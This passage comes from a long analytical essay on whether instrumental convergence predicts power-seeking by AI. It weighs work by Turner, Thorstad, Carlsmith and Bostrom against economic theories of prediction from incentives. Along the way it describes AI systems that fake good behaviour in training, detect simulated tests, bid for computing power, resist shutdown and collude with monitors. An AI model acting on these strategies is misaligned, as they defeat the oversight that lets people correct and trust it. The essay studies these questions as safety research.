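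In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) went on to criticize a counting argument about "schemers", systems that deceive their trainers while planning to gain power. Its premise is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, whereas an honest system's motives are more constrained. Its conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

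Turner borrows a reply from another essay, which applies the same reasoning to arithmetic. There are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and their sums can take 19,999 different values. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these addition problems. Such networks learn to add, because the learning process strongly favors some of the functions that fit the training data over others. If we instead counted every way of filling in the remaining answers, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, since nearly all of those ways are badly wrong.

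This example is an equally strong objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that goals are drawn at random. We can't get the probability that training will produce a given kind of goal by counting compatible goals unless we also know which goals the learning process favors. But it doesn't follow that training favors harmless goals, and Turner doesn't claim to have shown that scheming is impossible.

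In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, critics also argued that proponents of the counting argument hadn't meant to count functions. They might instead count the settings of a network's internal parameters, since many settings can produce the same function. This would be closer to how training works, but Turner doubts that anyone understands the space of parameters well enough to do it. Turner's skepticism covered systems that mostly learn to imitate text and are then lightly adjusted using human feedback. A commenter also asked about systems trained for a very long time to achieve outcomes, until they pursue specific outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since training for agency might well produce it, and the agency might be broad in scope. A forecaster should therefore find out how a system was trained before deciding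 how much weight to give to convergence.

### Whether training makes goals human-like

Thorstad thinks that what we know about training should make us much less worried. He considers two ways a system might acquire a bad goal. Its trainers might reward the wrong thing, or it might learn a goal that works well in training but leads to bad behavior elsewhere.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of rewarding the wrong thing. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living human tumors so that it can run more medical trials. Thorstad replies that this system understands instructions far too crudely. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have a good grasp of morality and so are much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's language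 model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused and explained that its purpose would be to save lives and end suffering.

Thorstad illustrates the other kind of error with an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects fewer such mistakes from systems that learn from text on nearly every area of human knowledge, because they encounter a much broader range of situations. He adds that a superintelligent agent would not need perfect training data or a perfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

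These considerations are quite strong evidence against the literal-minded machine of Russell's story, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has a real opportunity to gain power. A system can know what people think is right without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. GPT-4o's answers show that it could identify the reply a decent person would give, but a capable system with an ulterior goal could do the same. Even a model whose goals resemble ours might seek power, since some humans do.

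Training a system on a wider range of situations leaves fewer that are unfamiliar to it, but developers can't safely include a real chance to take control of the world. They can only simulate one, and a capable system might detect the simulation.

### Errors that testing doesn't reveal

Thorstad concedes that some errors in goals may occur and go undetected. He objects only that no one has shown these errors will be severe enough to make an agent accept humanity's disempowerment. His opponents reply that the goals that matter most may not show up in a capable agent's training record.

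*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reinforce a harmful goal. If a system with a harmful long-term goal predicts that its supervisors will penalize bad behavior, it will behave well for as long as they can penalize it. The high rewards it earns will then reinforce the harmful goal that led it to behave well. After training, it notices that its circumstances have changed and seeks power more openly. On this account, passing training is itself a convergent instrumental goal, because an agent with almost any goal benefits from reaching deployment with that goal intact.

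The parcel machine shows how much this matters to a forecaster. Suppose the operator leaves a spare server within its reach, and it doesn't touch it. Assume that a machine with the first goal, to sort as many parcels as possible, would have taken the server with a probability of 0.8, and that the others would always leave it alone. The probability of the first goal then falls from 0.25 to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) ≈ 0.06.

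But if the machine could tell that the server was a test, it would leave the server alone whichever goal it had. The probability would stay at 0.25, even after a thousand more tests of the same kind. Good behavior is evidence about a system's goals only to the extent that the system would have behaved differently with bad ones. The argument from concealment applies only to systems that can plan ahead and model their supervisors, so it gives little reason to distrust the record of a simple game-playing agent.

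Errors can also arise without deception. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake (final goals) with what they want as a means to something else (instrumental goals). If a company rewards an agent for raising revenue because revenue pays for better products, the agent may come to value revenue as a final goal. A forecaster could then predict that the agent will seek money even if it never reasons about what money is useful for.

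### Whether a model has a stable goal

All these arguments are about an agent that takes one goal from training into new situations. A language model might instead pursue different aims under different instructions, or follow rules of conduct that don't amount to pursuing any outcome.

Thorstad's exchanges with GPT-4o can't settle this, because he put each scenario to the model informally and reported its answers, not its actions. To find out whether a goal is stable, an experimenter would have to vary the wording, the stakes and the length of the task, and check whether the same goal still explained what the model did. Anthropic's transcript-grading result, described earlier, comes somewhat closer, since the models' grades seemed to serve the same purpose under two opposite sets of instructions. But that result covers only one task, so it doesn't show whether the models would pursue that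 purpose elsewhere.

If a model's goals depend heavily on its instructions, a forecaster should pay more attention to what people will ask it to do. Turner takes roughly this position in a 2024 memo. He sees little evidence that language models will threaten humanity unless someone directs them toward a large-scale task, and he worries about people who will build agents from them and assign such tasks. Someone who can read the instructions then knows at least part of the goal and can work out what resources the task would require.

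### What knowledge of goals does to the forecast

A forecaster who uses information like this will usually make better predictions, but those predictions will depend less on the instrumental convergence thesis. As Tarsney points out, a result that relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

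Suppose the operator now orders the parcel machine to stop. A forecaster is 80% sure that it wants to do whatever the operator wants, in which case it will certainly obey. For the other 20%, the forecaster has no idea what it wants, and relies on convergence to give resistance a probability of 0.9. The overall probability that it resists is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Convergence accounts for all of this risk. But even a proof that every unknown goal leads to resistance would raise it only to 0.2, while evidence that made the forecaster 99% sure of the machine's obedience would cut it to 0.009. Once we know a fair amount about how a system learned, investigating its goals is more useful than refining the argument about what most goals have in common.

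Knowing the goal can make the forecast less reassuring. If the forecaster discovered that the machine wanted to sort as many parcels as possible forever, the probability of resistance would probably rise well above 0.18. As in the convergence argument, the machine would have a reason to resist because it can't sort parcels when it is off, but the forecaster would no longer need to ask how many other goals provide the same reason.

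## Weighing costs, risks and rivals

Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. The money is equally useful in both cases, but the effort and sacrifice needed to get it and the chance of success differ. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this comparison in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to explain why most people seek little power in their present circumstances. A forecaster who has shown that something would be useful to an agent must therefore also estimate what the agent would risk and give up by trying to get it.

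### The risk an agent will accept

Suppose an agent can either make a bid for something useful or carry on without it. Let S be the utility it expects if the bid succeeds, F its utility if the bid fails, and N its utility if it doesn't try. If the probability of failure is p, the expected utility of trying is (1 − p) × S + p × F. This is greater than N when

p < (S − N) / (S − F).

The right-hand side is the highest risk of failure the agent will accept. It equals what the agent would gain by succeeding, divided by the difference in value between success and failure.

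Two agents might both value success at 0.9 and failure at 0.2. The struggling agent has a utility of 0.5 if it doesn't try, so it accepts a risk of failure of up to (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 57%. The comfortable agent has 0.85 if it doesn't try, so it accepts a risk of only up to (0.9 − 0.85) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 7%. If the attempt has a 30% chance of failing, only the struggling agent will try.

The threshold stays the same if we add a constant to all three utilities or multiply them by the same positive number. The forecaster therefore only needs to know one thing about the agent's goals: how far its present prospects lie along the scale from failure to success. The comfortable agent's prospects are 93% of the way up, so it needs a chance of success above 93%.

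N must stand for the agent's best alternative to bidding now, which may be to bid later. The struggling agent values a bid with a 30% risk at 0.69. If the risk will fall to 10% next year, a bid then is worth 0.83. Assuming that replacement is as bad for the agent as failure, it should wait unless it thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that its operator will replace it first. A forecaster who sees no attempt this year therefore can't conclude that the agent doesn't want to make one, since it may be waiting for a lower risk.

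### The bid for computing power

Consider again the machine that can keep within its limits (Continue) or bid for more computing power (Expand). If it is the demanding agent, which wants only one of the four outcomes, it values success at 1, failure at 1/4 and continuing at 1/3. It accepts a risk of up to

(1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/4) = 8/9.

The content agent, which can already rule out the one outcome it dislikes, has a threshold of zero.

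The forecaster can study the probability of failure without knowing the machine's goals, by testing the operator's passwords and alarms. The machine's choice, however, depends on its own estimate of this probability, which may be wrong. It also depends on the three utilities, which the forecaster can't work out without knowing the goals.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 40% probability to goals with a threshold of 8/9, 40% to goals with a threshold of 7%, and 20% to goals with a threshold of zero. The probability of Expand is then 0.4 if a bid would fail two times in three, and 0.8 if it would fail one time in twenty. The forecaster can therefore predict how the number of attempts will change as security gets weaker, and that prediction is easier to check than a single probability.

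### When an incentive is strong enough

In 2022, Carlsmith wrote that an agent pursuing a faulty objective will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he says he left this idea too vague in some of his earlier work. Part of an agent's motivation may favor power, but we need to know whether all of its motives and options together make seeking power the better choice.

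He sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to go rogue, which means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended:

- Agency: the AI makes plans, carries them through and considers plans that involve going rogue.
- Motivation: it cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it.
- Incentives: its best rogue plan is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative.

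Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the first two conditions, or come close, because a good automated employee would meet them. He finds the argument for the third condition much less clear.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job (satisfaction), how much she wants $10 million under those circumstances (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears being caught (failure aversion). With even odds and no scruples, she should steal only if her present life is worth less to her than the average of what success and failure would be worth to her.

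| Part of the threshold | Carlsmith's factor | What someone else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Value without trying | Satisfaction | What the agent may do and keep |
| Value of success | Ambition | What the agent could take |
| Value of failure | Failure aversion | What happens to an agent that fails |
| Cost of the attempt itself | Inhibition | Which methods would work |
| Probability of failure | Chance of success | Security and monitoring |

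Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of this account, reconstructs the classic argument that a superintelligence would take over the world. The argument assumes that the superintelligence could do so very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, it can ignore what would happen if it failed. If it has many methods, it can probably find one it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative would then be enough for it to try.

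Even this slight preference doesn't follow automatically. Someone might enjoy being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one he could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Carlsmith also imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with his family. Conquering the world would let him check the paperclip repeatedly, but it would take him away from his family for a month. He would reasonably stay home and be a little less sure about the paperclip.

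### Goals that are soon satisfied

The 32-paperclip agent described by Bostrom keeps acquiring resources to recheck its work only as long as this costs it nothing and no other action would serve it better. We can see how much depends on this condition by adding a risk. Suppose the agent gives a utility of 1 to having 32 correct paperclips and 0 to anything else, and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. With more computers it could become practically certain, but if its operator caught it taking them, he would melt the paperclips down. The threshold is then about

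(1 − 0.999) / (1 − 0) = 0.001.

The agent will accept a risk no greater than its remaining doubt. If that doubt is 0.1%, a 1% chance of being caught is ten times too high. Each successful check reduces the doubt and so makes the agent more cautious. Carlsmith likewise says that world conquest would be less appealing to an agent that wants just one paperclip if it carried a 1% chance of losing the only one it has.

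An agent with a goal it can fully achieve isn't always cautious, because it may fear losing what it has achieved. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will recycle the paperclips, and more resources would let it prevent this, its threshold rises to about 5%. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet better or to calculate how to use the planet more efficiently.

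He expects that a superintelligence without rivals would eventually need very few resources to do this. It would have to build and launch only one successful self-reproducing space probe, whose descendants would collect the rest. But he also says that agents that can't easily acquire and use resources may often find that getting more isn't worth any of what they already have. The 32-paperclip argument therefore supports much weaker predictions about a system on rented servers than about one that can already colonize space.

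### Impatience

Gaining power takes time, so an agent with an urgent goal may not pursue it. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or hoard resources would delay the milk.

How far ahead an agent must care about the future for seeking power to be worthwhile depends on how quickly it can gain power and use it. Suppose a bid for computing power takes ten days, during which the agent does no other work, and then doubles its speed. If the agent has T days in total, it completes T days' worth of work by continuing and 2 × (T − 10) by expanding. Even if success is certain, expanding is better only when T is more than 20. An agent that could take the computers in ten minutes would gain from the bid on a much shorter job.

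Bostrom argues that an agent that is already expanding needn't stop just because it values resources less the later it gets them. The benefits of a probe launched 100 million years from now count for almost nothing to it today, but so does the cost of launching the probe. Discounting shrinks both, so it doesn't change which is larger. This holds only when the cost and the benefit come fairly close together. Bostrom accepts that a high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in technology, where the costs come long before the benefits.

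Developers could try to build agents that care only about the near future. Carlsmith thinks this might help, but he expects people to want long-term work done, such as running a factory or growing a company over five years. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce long-term goals by default. An agent could also acquire a long-term goal by accident, for example by interpreting "avoid harm" to include harm in the distant future.

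*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) warns that giving a very powerful AI short-term preferences could backfire. If humans produce things the AI wants, harming humans reduces what it can get from them later. An AI that cares about the long run therefore has a reason to restrain itself and may even help humans prosper, while one that doesn't will take what it can now. This argument holds only if humans remain worth more to the AI than anything it could replace them with. An impatient agent may therefore be less likely to begin a long struggle for power, but more likely to do damage if it can already take power.

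### Aversion to certain acts

Some agents object to what they would have to do to succeed, as Thorstad does to robbing a bank. If making the attempt costs an agent c in utility, whether or not it succeeds, the threshold becomes

(S − N − c) / (S − F).

A cost of 0.1 lowers the struggling agent's threshold from 57% to 43%. A cost of 0.4 or more stops it from trying.

An aversion to one method of gaining power stops an agent only if it can't find another. An agent that won't lie might mislead people with true statements, or do something it doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith thinks such gaps matter a lot when an agent has many ways to gain power, but less when it has only a few, such as breaking into data centers or deceiving its operators. In that case, even fairly crude training against deception could change its decision. Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent averse to nearly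 everything, because it would then be useless.

### Rivals

Bostrom applies his argument for unlimited expansion mainly to a superintelligence with no serious opposition. A latecomer may find that others have already claimed every resource it could reach. If a superintelligence doesn't know whether it has rivals, strategic considerations complicate its convergent reasons in ways that he says we don't fully understand. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by another superintelligence. He acknowledges that all this may be an important qualification to his examples.

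Rivals make failure more likely. They also make success less valuable if the winner has to share or the fighting destroys much of what it wanted. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay argues that for these reasons trade is usually better than conquest, even for an AI that doesn't share our values. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its labor and buy them. Other AIs would also oppose any one AI that tried to rule, so a war might have humans and AIs on both sides. The commenter adds that almost nobody else shares all of their values, yet nobody has violently disempowered them.

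This is a good reason to include lawful work among an agent's options. The comparison with people is weaker, because people have similar abilities and depend on one another. Lawful work helps an AI only if it can keep what it earns. Another commenter expects a misaligned AI to place almost no value on its peaceful options, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and we couldn't credibly promise it a share in the future.

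Rivals can also make an agent more willing to take risks by threatening what it already has. Suppose the comfortable agent thinks there is an even chance that its operator will shut it down if it does nothing, and that shutdown is as bad for it as a failed bid. The value of not trying then falls from 0.85 to 0.525, and the risk of failure it will accept rises from 7% to 54%, even though its goals haven't changed.

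*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes this danger as a game between humans and an AI with general abilities. The humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting humans who trust it, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change alone) is for the humans to try to shut the AI down and the AI to fight. If it would lose by fighting them, it does best to cooperate as long as they trust it. The game can't show which case applies, because that depends on the AI's goals and its chance of winning. A forecaster should ask what the AI expects its operator to do, since expecting a shutdown could move it from one case to the other.

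Other AIs may also help an agent instead of opposing it. Suppose a monitoring system would catch the struggling agent 90% of the time. The agent will accept a risk of only 57%, so it won't try. But if the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the monitor will let it succeed, its risk falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, so it will try. Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that work together because they share a goal from those that make a deal. Copies of the same system are more likely to share goals, but even they might each want power for themselves.

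### Bargaining and punishment

As well as relying on security, an operator can offer an agent resources for cooperating. How much it must offer depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent that rebels has an even chance of winning all the available resources and gets nothing if it loses. If its utility is proportional to its share of the resources, it won't accept less than half of them to cooperate. But if its utility is the tenth root of its share, an offer of 1/1024 of the resources is as good as rebelling, because the tenth root of 1/1024 is 1/2.

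*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) starts from a proposal to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate, which would be affordable only if the AIs were highly risk-averse. Its experiments suggest that developers can train risk aversion into a model's character. A forecaster who doesn't know whether this training has worked can't predict whether a modest payment would secure cooperation.

Two sides may fail to agree even when both would gain. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), intelligence doesn't guarantee good bargaining. The parties may be unable to commit to an agreement, or may already have made threats that they can't all carry out. They may also disagree about what is fair or misjudge one another's strength. An AI might make credible promises more easily if it could let others verify its goals, but its operator would also have to convince the AI that people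 would keep theirs.

Punishment makes failure worse, which lowers the highest risk of failure an agent will accept. For the struggling agent, that risk falls from 57% to 44% if failure is worth 0 instead of 0.2, and to 21% if failure is worth −1. But no finite punishment lowers it to zero as long as success is better than not trying. Raising the value of not trying from 0.5 to 0.9 does lower it to zero, because the agent then has nothing to gain by trying. Rewarding an agent for not trying is therefore more reliable than threatening it when it is very unlikely to fail.

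An operator also needs to know what the agent would see as a punishment. Shutdown is a severe loss to an agent with years of work left, but hardly matters to one that has finished or expects a copy of itself to carry on. Carlsmith compares an AI to a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. An employer can hire Bob safely without changing that desire by paying him, keeping him away from the company's bank account and relying on the law to deter theft. These arrangements might stop working if Bob became a much better hacker, even if his desires stayed the same.

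### Whether prediction improves with intelligence

Bostrom thinks convergent reasons become more useful for prediction as agents become more intelligent, because an intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help it. He is right that intelligence makes an agent more likely to act on the good reasons it has. A less capable agent might never notice a promising bid, or might attempt a hopeless one because it misjudged the odds, so a forecaster has to predict its mistakes as well.

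Some people argue that a superintelligence will be willing to seek power because the costs of doing so will be low. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. If we don't know what it wants, we can't say that its costs will fall as its intelligence grows.

His objection is right about some costs but too strong about others. Greater ability should reduce the time and energy an agent needs for a task and make it less likely to fail, whatever it wants. But it needn't weaken an aversion to theft, or make an agent happy to interrupt work it values for its own sake. Greater ability may also improve what the agent can achieve without seeking power. If the struggling agent learned to do its permitted work so well that its present value rose to 0.85, it would become as cautious as the comfortable one, though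 its chance of winning power might have grown too.

More intelligence also makes it harder for a forecaster to list the agent's options. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that advanced AI is useful partly because it can find solutions that people wouldn't think of. Suppose the best plan the forecaster can find for the struggling agent has a 60% chance of failure, just above the risk the agent will accept, so the forecaster predicts that the agent won't try. If the agent finds a plan with a 30% chance of failure, the agent will try. But if it also finds a lawful way to get nearly everything it wanted, it may not try even with the better plan.

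Greater intelligence makes a forecaster surer that an agent will choose its best option, but often less sure which option that is. This uncertainty matters less when an attempt to gain power is almost guaranteed to succeed, since even an agent that is comfortable with its situation will then try. As Tarsney argues, instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Among agents without that chance, a moderately capable one may be easier to predict than a brilliant one, because people can still work out most of the moderately capable agent's options.

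## How the method compares with predicting people and firms from incentives

If a government taxes sugar, economists will predict that people buy less of it, without first finding out why each person buys it. Predictions like this often come true. Instrumental convergence also infers behavior from an agent's circumstances with little knowledge of its motives, so the economists' success might seem to support it as a forecasting method. How much support it gives depends on why the economists' predictions work and whether those reasons also apply to an artificial agent.

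### Selection among firms

Textbooks assume that firms maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this assumption gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty. Each plan has a range of possible results, and a manager can't use the rule "maximize profit" to choose between a plan with a higher average profit and one with less risk of a large loss.

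Alchian thought economists can still make predictions because the market selects firms that make a profit and eliminates those that make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving after the others have run out of gas, although no traveler planned for this. If the gas stations move to another road, the pattern of travel will change even if every traveler keeps to the same route.

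Such a prediction is about a population and may be true of it without being true of any member. Suppose wages rise, and every employer honestly says he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use less labor and more machinery now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labor, even if no firm has changed anything.

Alchian believed that managers copy successful firms and learn by trial and error rather than act blindly, but neither method reliably finds the best plan. Trial and error can stop short of it, just as a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to climb down. The market can select only from plans that someone has tried, and a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors to survive.

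Survival is therefore poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, luck alone would leave about a hundred pairs still playing. We can't infer anything from a firm's long life until we know how many firms started with it.

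The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how successful habits last or spread if nobody chose them deliberately. He added that selection has little effect where competition is weak.

Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) defends the textbook assumption in a different way. He held that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he calculates the angles with complicated formulas, though he doesn't. Similarly, we can treat firms as if they knew their costs and demand and maximized their expected returns. One of his reasons was that a business that behaved very differently would be unlikely to last. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, find a similar justification in Alchian.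 On their reading, firms can't maximize profit, but markets favor those that best fit their environment. Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's, because a firm can survive on positive profits far below the maximum.

A forecaster could likewise treat an AI as if it maximized expected utility, without claiming that it calculates utilities. But the forecaster would need some form of selection to take the place of the market. Training provides this to some extent by strengthening behavior that earns reward, and developers also withdraw systems that sell badly. Both kinds of selection support predictions about situations like those in which the selection took place. But when an AI gets its first real chance to seize computing power, no earlier selection will have removed AIs that pass up such chances. Alchian's observer similarly couldn't have predicted which road any of the travelers would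 take when they left Chicago.

*The Selfish Machine* discusses an argument by Zador and LeCun (2019) that AIs will have no human-like drive for dominance, because AIs won't be produced by natural selection. One reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't require natural selection, since an agent that plans well can work out that survival would be useful. This reply is fair, but it makes the thesis depend on the agent's planning, which Alchian's method let economists ignore.

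### Buyers who choose at random

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker used budget limits to derive that average demand falls when the price rises, without assuming anything about buyers' tastes. Suppose a shopper has $100 to divide between coffee and everything else, and picks an amount of coffee at random, with every affordable amount equally likely. At $10 a bag she can buy 0 to 10 bags, so she buys 5 on average. At $20 a bag she can buy 0 to 5, so she buys 2.5 on average.

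Peck (2006) gives a more general version. If each shopper spends a random share of income on the good, then

average amount bought = average share × income / price.

Choosing at random along the budget gives an average share of 1/2. With an average share of 0.3, shoppers would buy 3 bags at $10 and 1.5 at $20. A higher price reduces demand for any average share between 0 and 1, as long as the share stays the same when the price changes. That is an assumption about behavior, because shoppers who raised their average share from 0.3 to 0.7 in response to the higher price would buy 3.5 bags at $20, more than the 3 they bought at $10.

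Sundstrom (2014) concludes that much of what the theory of the rational consumer predicts comes from changes in the budget, not from the rules people use to choose within it. He also warns against reading too much into Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". The model explains why demand falls as the price rises, but falling demand doesn't make the market efficient or show that shoppers maximize anything. By Friedman's standard, assuming that shoppers choose at random works as well as assuming that they are rational, because both assumptions lead to the same prediction.

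*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used these random shoppers as an alternative to rational ones. A simple example shows why this comparison is necessary. A shopper has $100 a week to spend on coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs $10 and tea $20, and in the second week the prices are reversed. She is inconsistent if each week she buys a combination that would have cost her less than $100 in the other week, because each choice then implies that she prefers it to the other. A random shopper has a 1/3 chance of picking such a combination in each week, so her chance of failing this test of rationality is only 1/9. Anyone who reports that an AI chooses consistently should first work out how often a random chooser would have done so.

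Becker's prediction also relies on averaging over many shoppers. One random shopper has a 1/4 chance of buying more coffee after the price doubles. If 100 shoppers choose independently, the chance that they buy more in total is practically zero. But if the 100 shoppers are copies of a single program and all make the same choice, the chance is still 1/4. A forecaster predicting what the first superintelligence will do has a sample of one, and copies of it wouldn't necessarily add independent choices to average over.

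*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) recounts a different problem, which the economist Israel Kirzner raised in his exchange with Becker. Kirzner pointed out that Becker still relied on rationality, because he assumed that consumers take prices as given. A shopper who can't change the price or her income has to stay within her budget. Likewise, if an AI has a fixed allowance for computing power and the price of computing doubles, we can expect it to buy less on average, whatever it wants. But the earlier forecast about the machine that may Expand is about whether it will break out of its allowance. We can't use Becker's argument to predict this, because it assumes that nobody exceeds their budget.

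### How little rationality implies about demand

Becker's shoppers have a fixed amount of money, but in a whole economy people get their income by selling their labor and what they own, so a change in prices also changes incomes. In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu investigated what we can infer about total demand in such an economy if we know only that everyone maximizes utility. They studied excess demand, the amount people want of each good minus the amount available.

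They found that rationality puts very few limits on excess demand:

- It changes smoothly with prices, without sudden jumps.
- It stays the same if all prices double, since incomes double too.
- Its total value across all markets is zero, because people pay for everything they buy by selling something else.

As long as no price is too close to zero, any pattern of excess demand that meets these conditions could come from some economy of rational consumers, provided it has at least as many consumers as goods. So demand for a good need not fall when its price rises.

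For example, suppose farmers own 12 loaves of bread and want equal amounts of bread and cloth. Weavers own 12 meters of cloth and want exactly 3 loaves and as much cloth as possible. If a loaf costs 1 meter of cloth, the farmers' bread is worth 12 meters, so they can have 6 loaves and 6 meters. If the price doubles, their bread is worth 24 meters, so they can have 8 loaves and 8 meters. The weavers still want 3 loaves. Total demand for bread rises from 9 loaves to 11 because the higher price makes the farmers richer and they use some of the gain to keep more bread.

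To get a law of demand for the whole market, economists therefore have to add assumptions about how tastes and incomes are distributed. Forecasters of AI similarly have to add assumptions about which goals are common. Expected utility maximization is compatible with a machine that only spins in place, so predictions about power-seeking depend mostly on those added assumptions.

These results concern the total demand of many agents, so the parallel isn't exact. A single rational shopper with a known budget must still be consistent from one week to the next. The results apply more directly to a future economy in which many AIs trade with one another. Even if each AI were individually predictable, their total demand for electricity might rise with its price if the AIs that owned the power stations also wanted to use more power.

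### Where the environment leaves little choice

If rationality implies so little, we need another explanation for why economists often predict well. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argue in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994; summarized in Protevi's 2016 *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*) that rational choice predictions often succeed because of features of people's environment, not because of what goes on in their heads. They write that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

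Satz and Ferejohn's examples are firms, political parties and poor peasants. A firm in a competitive market has to make money whether its owner loves money, her family or the product. Political parties are much easier to predict than individual voters, because parties have to compete for votes. James Scott found that peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk, since one bad harvest could kill them. In each case we can replace the people involved and expect the same behavior from their successors. The economist can work out what someone in that position would have to want without asking them. Satz and Ferejohn warn against treating these inferred wants as a theory of human psychology.

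If they are right, a forecaster should ask which constraints would leave a superintelligence with so little choice. Physics would limit it, since computation uses energy and no signal travels faster than light, but these limits leave an enormous range of possible projects. We can't infer from a shortage of energy whether an agent will use what it has to make paperclips or to calculate pi. The peasant is predictable because nearly every alternative to caution could kill him. His landlord faces the same weather but would survive a loss, so he can gamble, plant an orchard, or neglect his fields and write poetry. An AI that became more capable would be more like the landlord, because it would have more options.

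Operators, customers and laws tightly limit today's AI systems. A system that depends on its operator for electricity can do only what the operator will tolerate. We can predict much of its behavior from that dependence, but not much about what it would do if it no longer needed the operator. The dependence also gives us no reason to expect the system to try to gain power in the meantime, because under these constraints it survives by being useful and staying within its limits.

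Satz and Ferejohn expect prediction to work best when an agent has very few options, whereas Tarsney's results are strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Both can be right, because in both cases the agent's choice hardly depends on its goals. The peasant can survive only one of his options, and an agent that could gain absolute power would keep all its other options by doing so. Prediction is harder in cases between these extremes, such as the choice between Continue and Expand.

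Competition among AIs might bring back the tighter kind of constraint. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the mathematician Olle Häggström, the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy consider AIs that change their own goals in order to bargain, make promises or resist threats. In a highly competitive environment, such AIs might end up with nearly the same final goals, the ones that best influence other agents. A forecaster could then infer their goals from their situation, as an economist does with a firm.

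*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives an example of this kind of pressure. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips and the captor can read its code to check that the change is real. This doesn't help a forecaster predict a superintelligence that has no rivals, or whose rivals can't see its goals.

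In a later reply to critics of rational choice theory, Ferejohn and Satz concede that the mechanism behind people's actions may be the same across contexts only for certain classes of choices. A method that works for firms in a competitive market may therefore fail elsewhere, even for other human choices.

### Windshields and day-care centers

Two field studies from the 1990s tested the simple prediction that people do more of something when it pays better and less when it costs more. Both show how much can depend on the details of a situation.

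Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, a company that replaces car windshields. In 1994 and 1995, new managers gradually moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay for each unit of work. Lazear's model gives each worker a utility of

income − C(e)/A,

where e is the worker's output, C(e) is the cost in effort of producing it, and A is ability. More able workers therefore find any given output less of a strain. With an hourly wage, everyone does the minimum that the firm will accept, because doing more brings no more pay.

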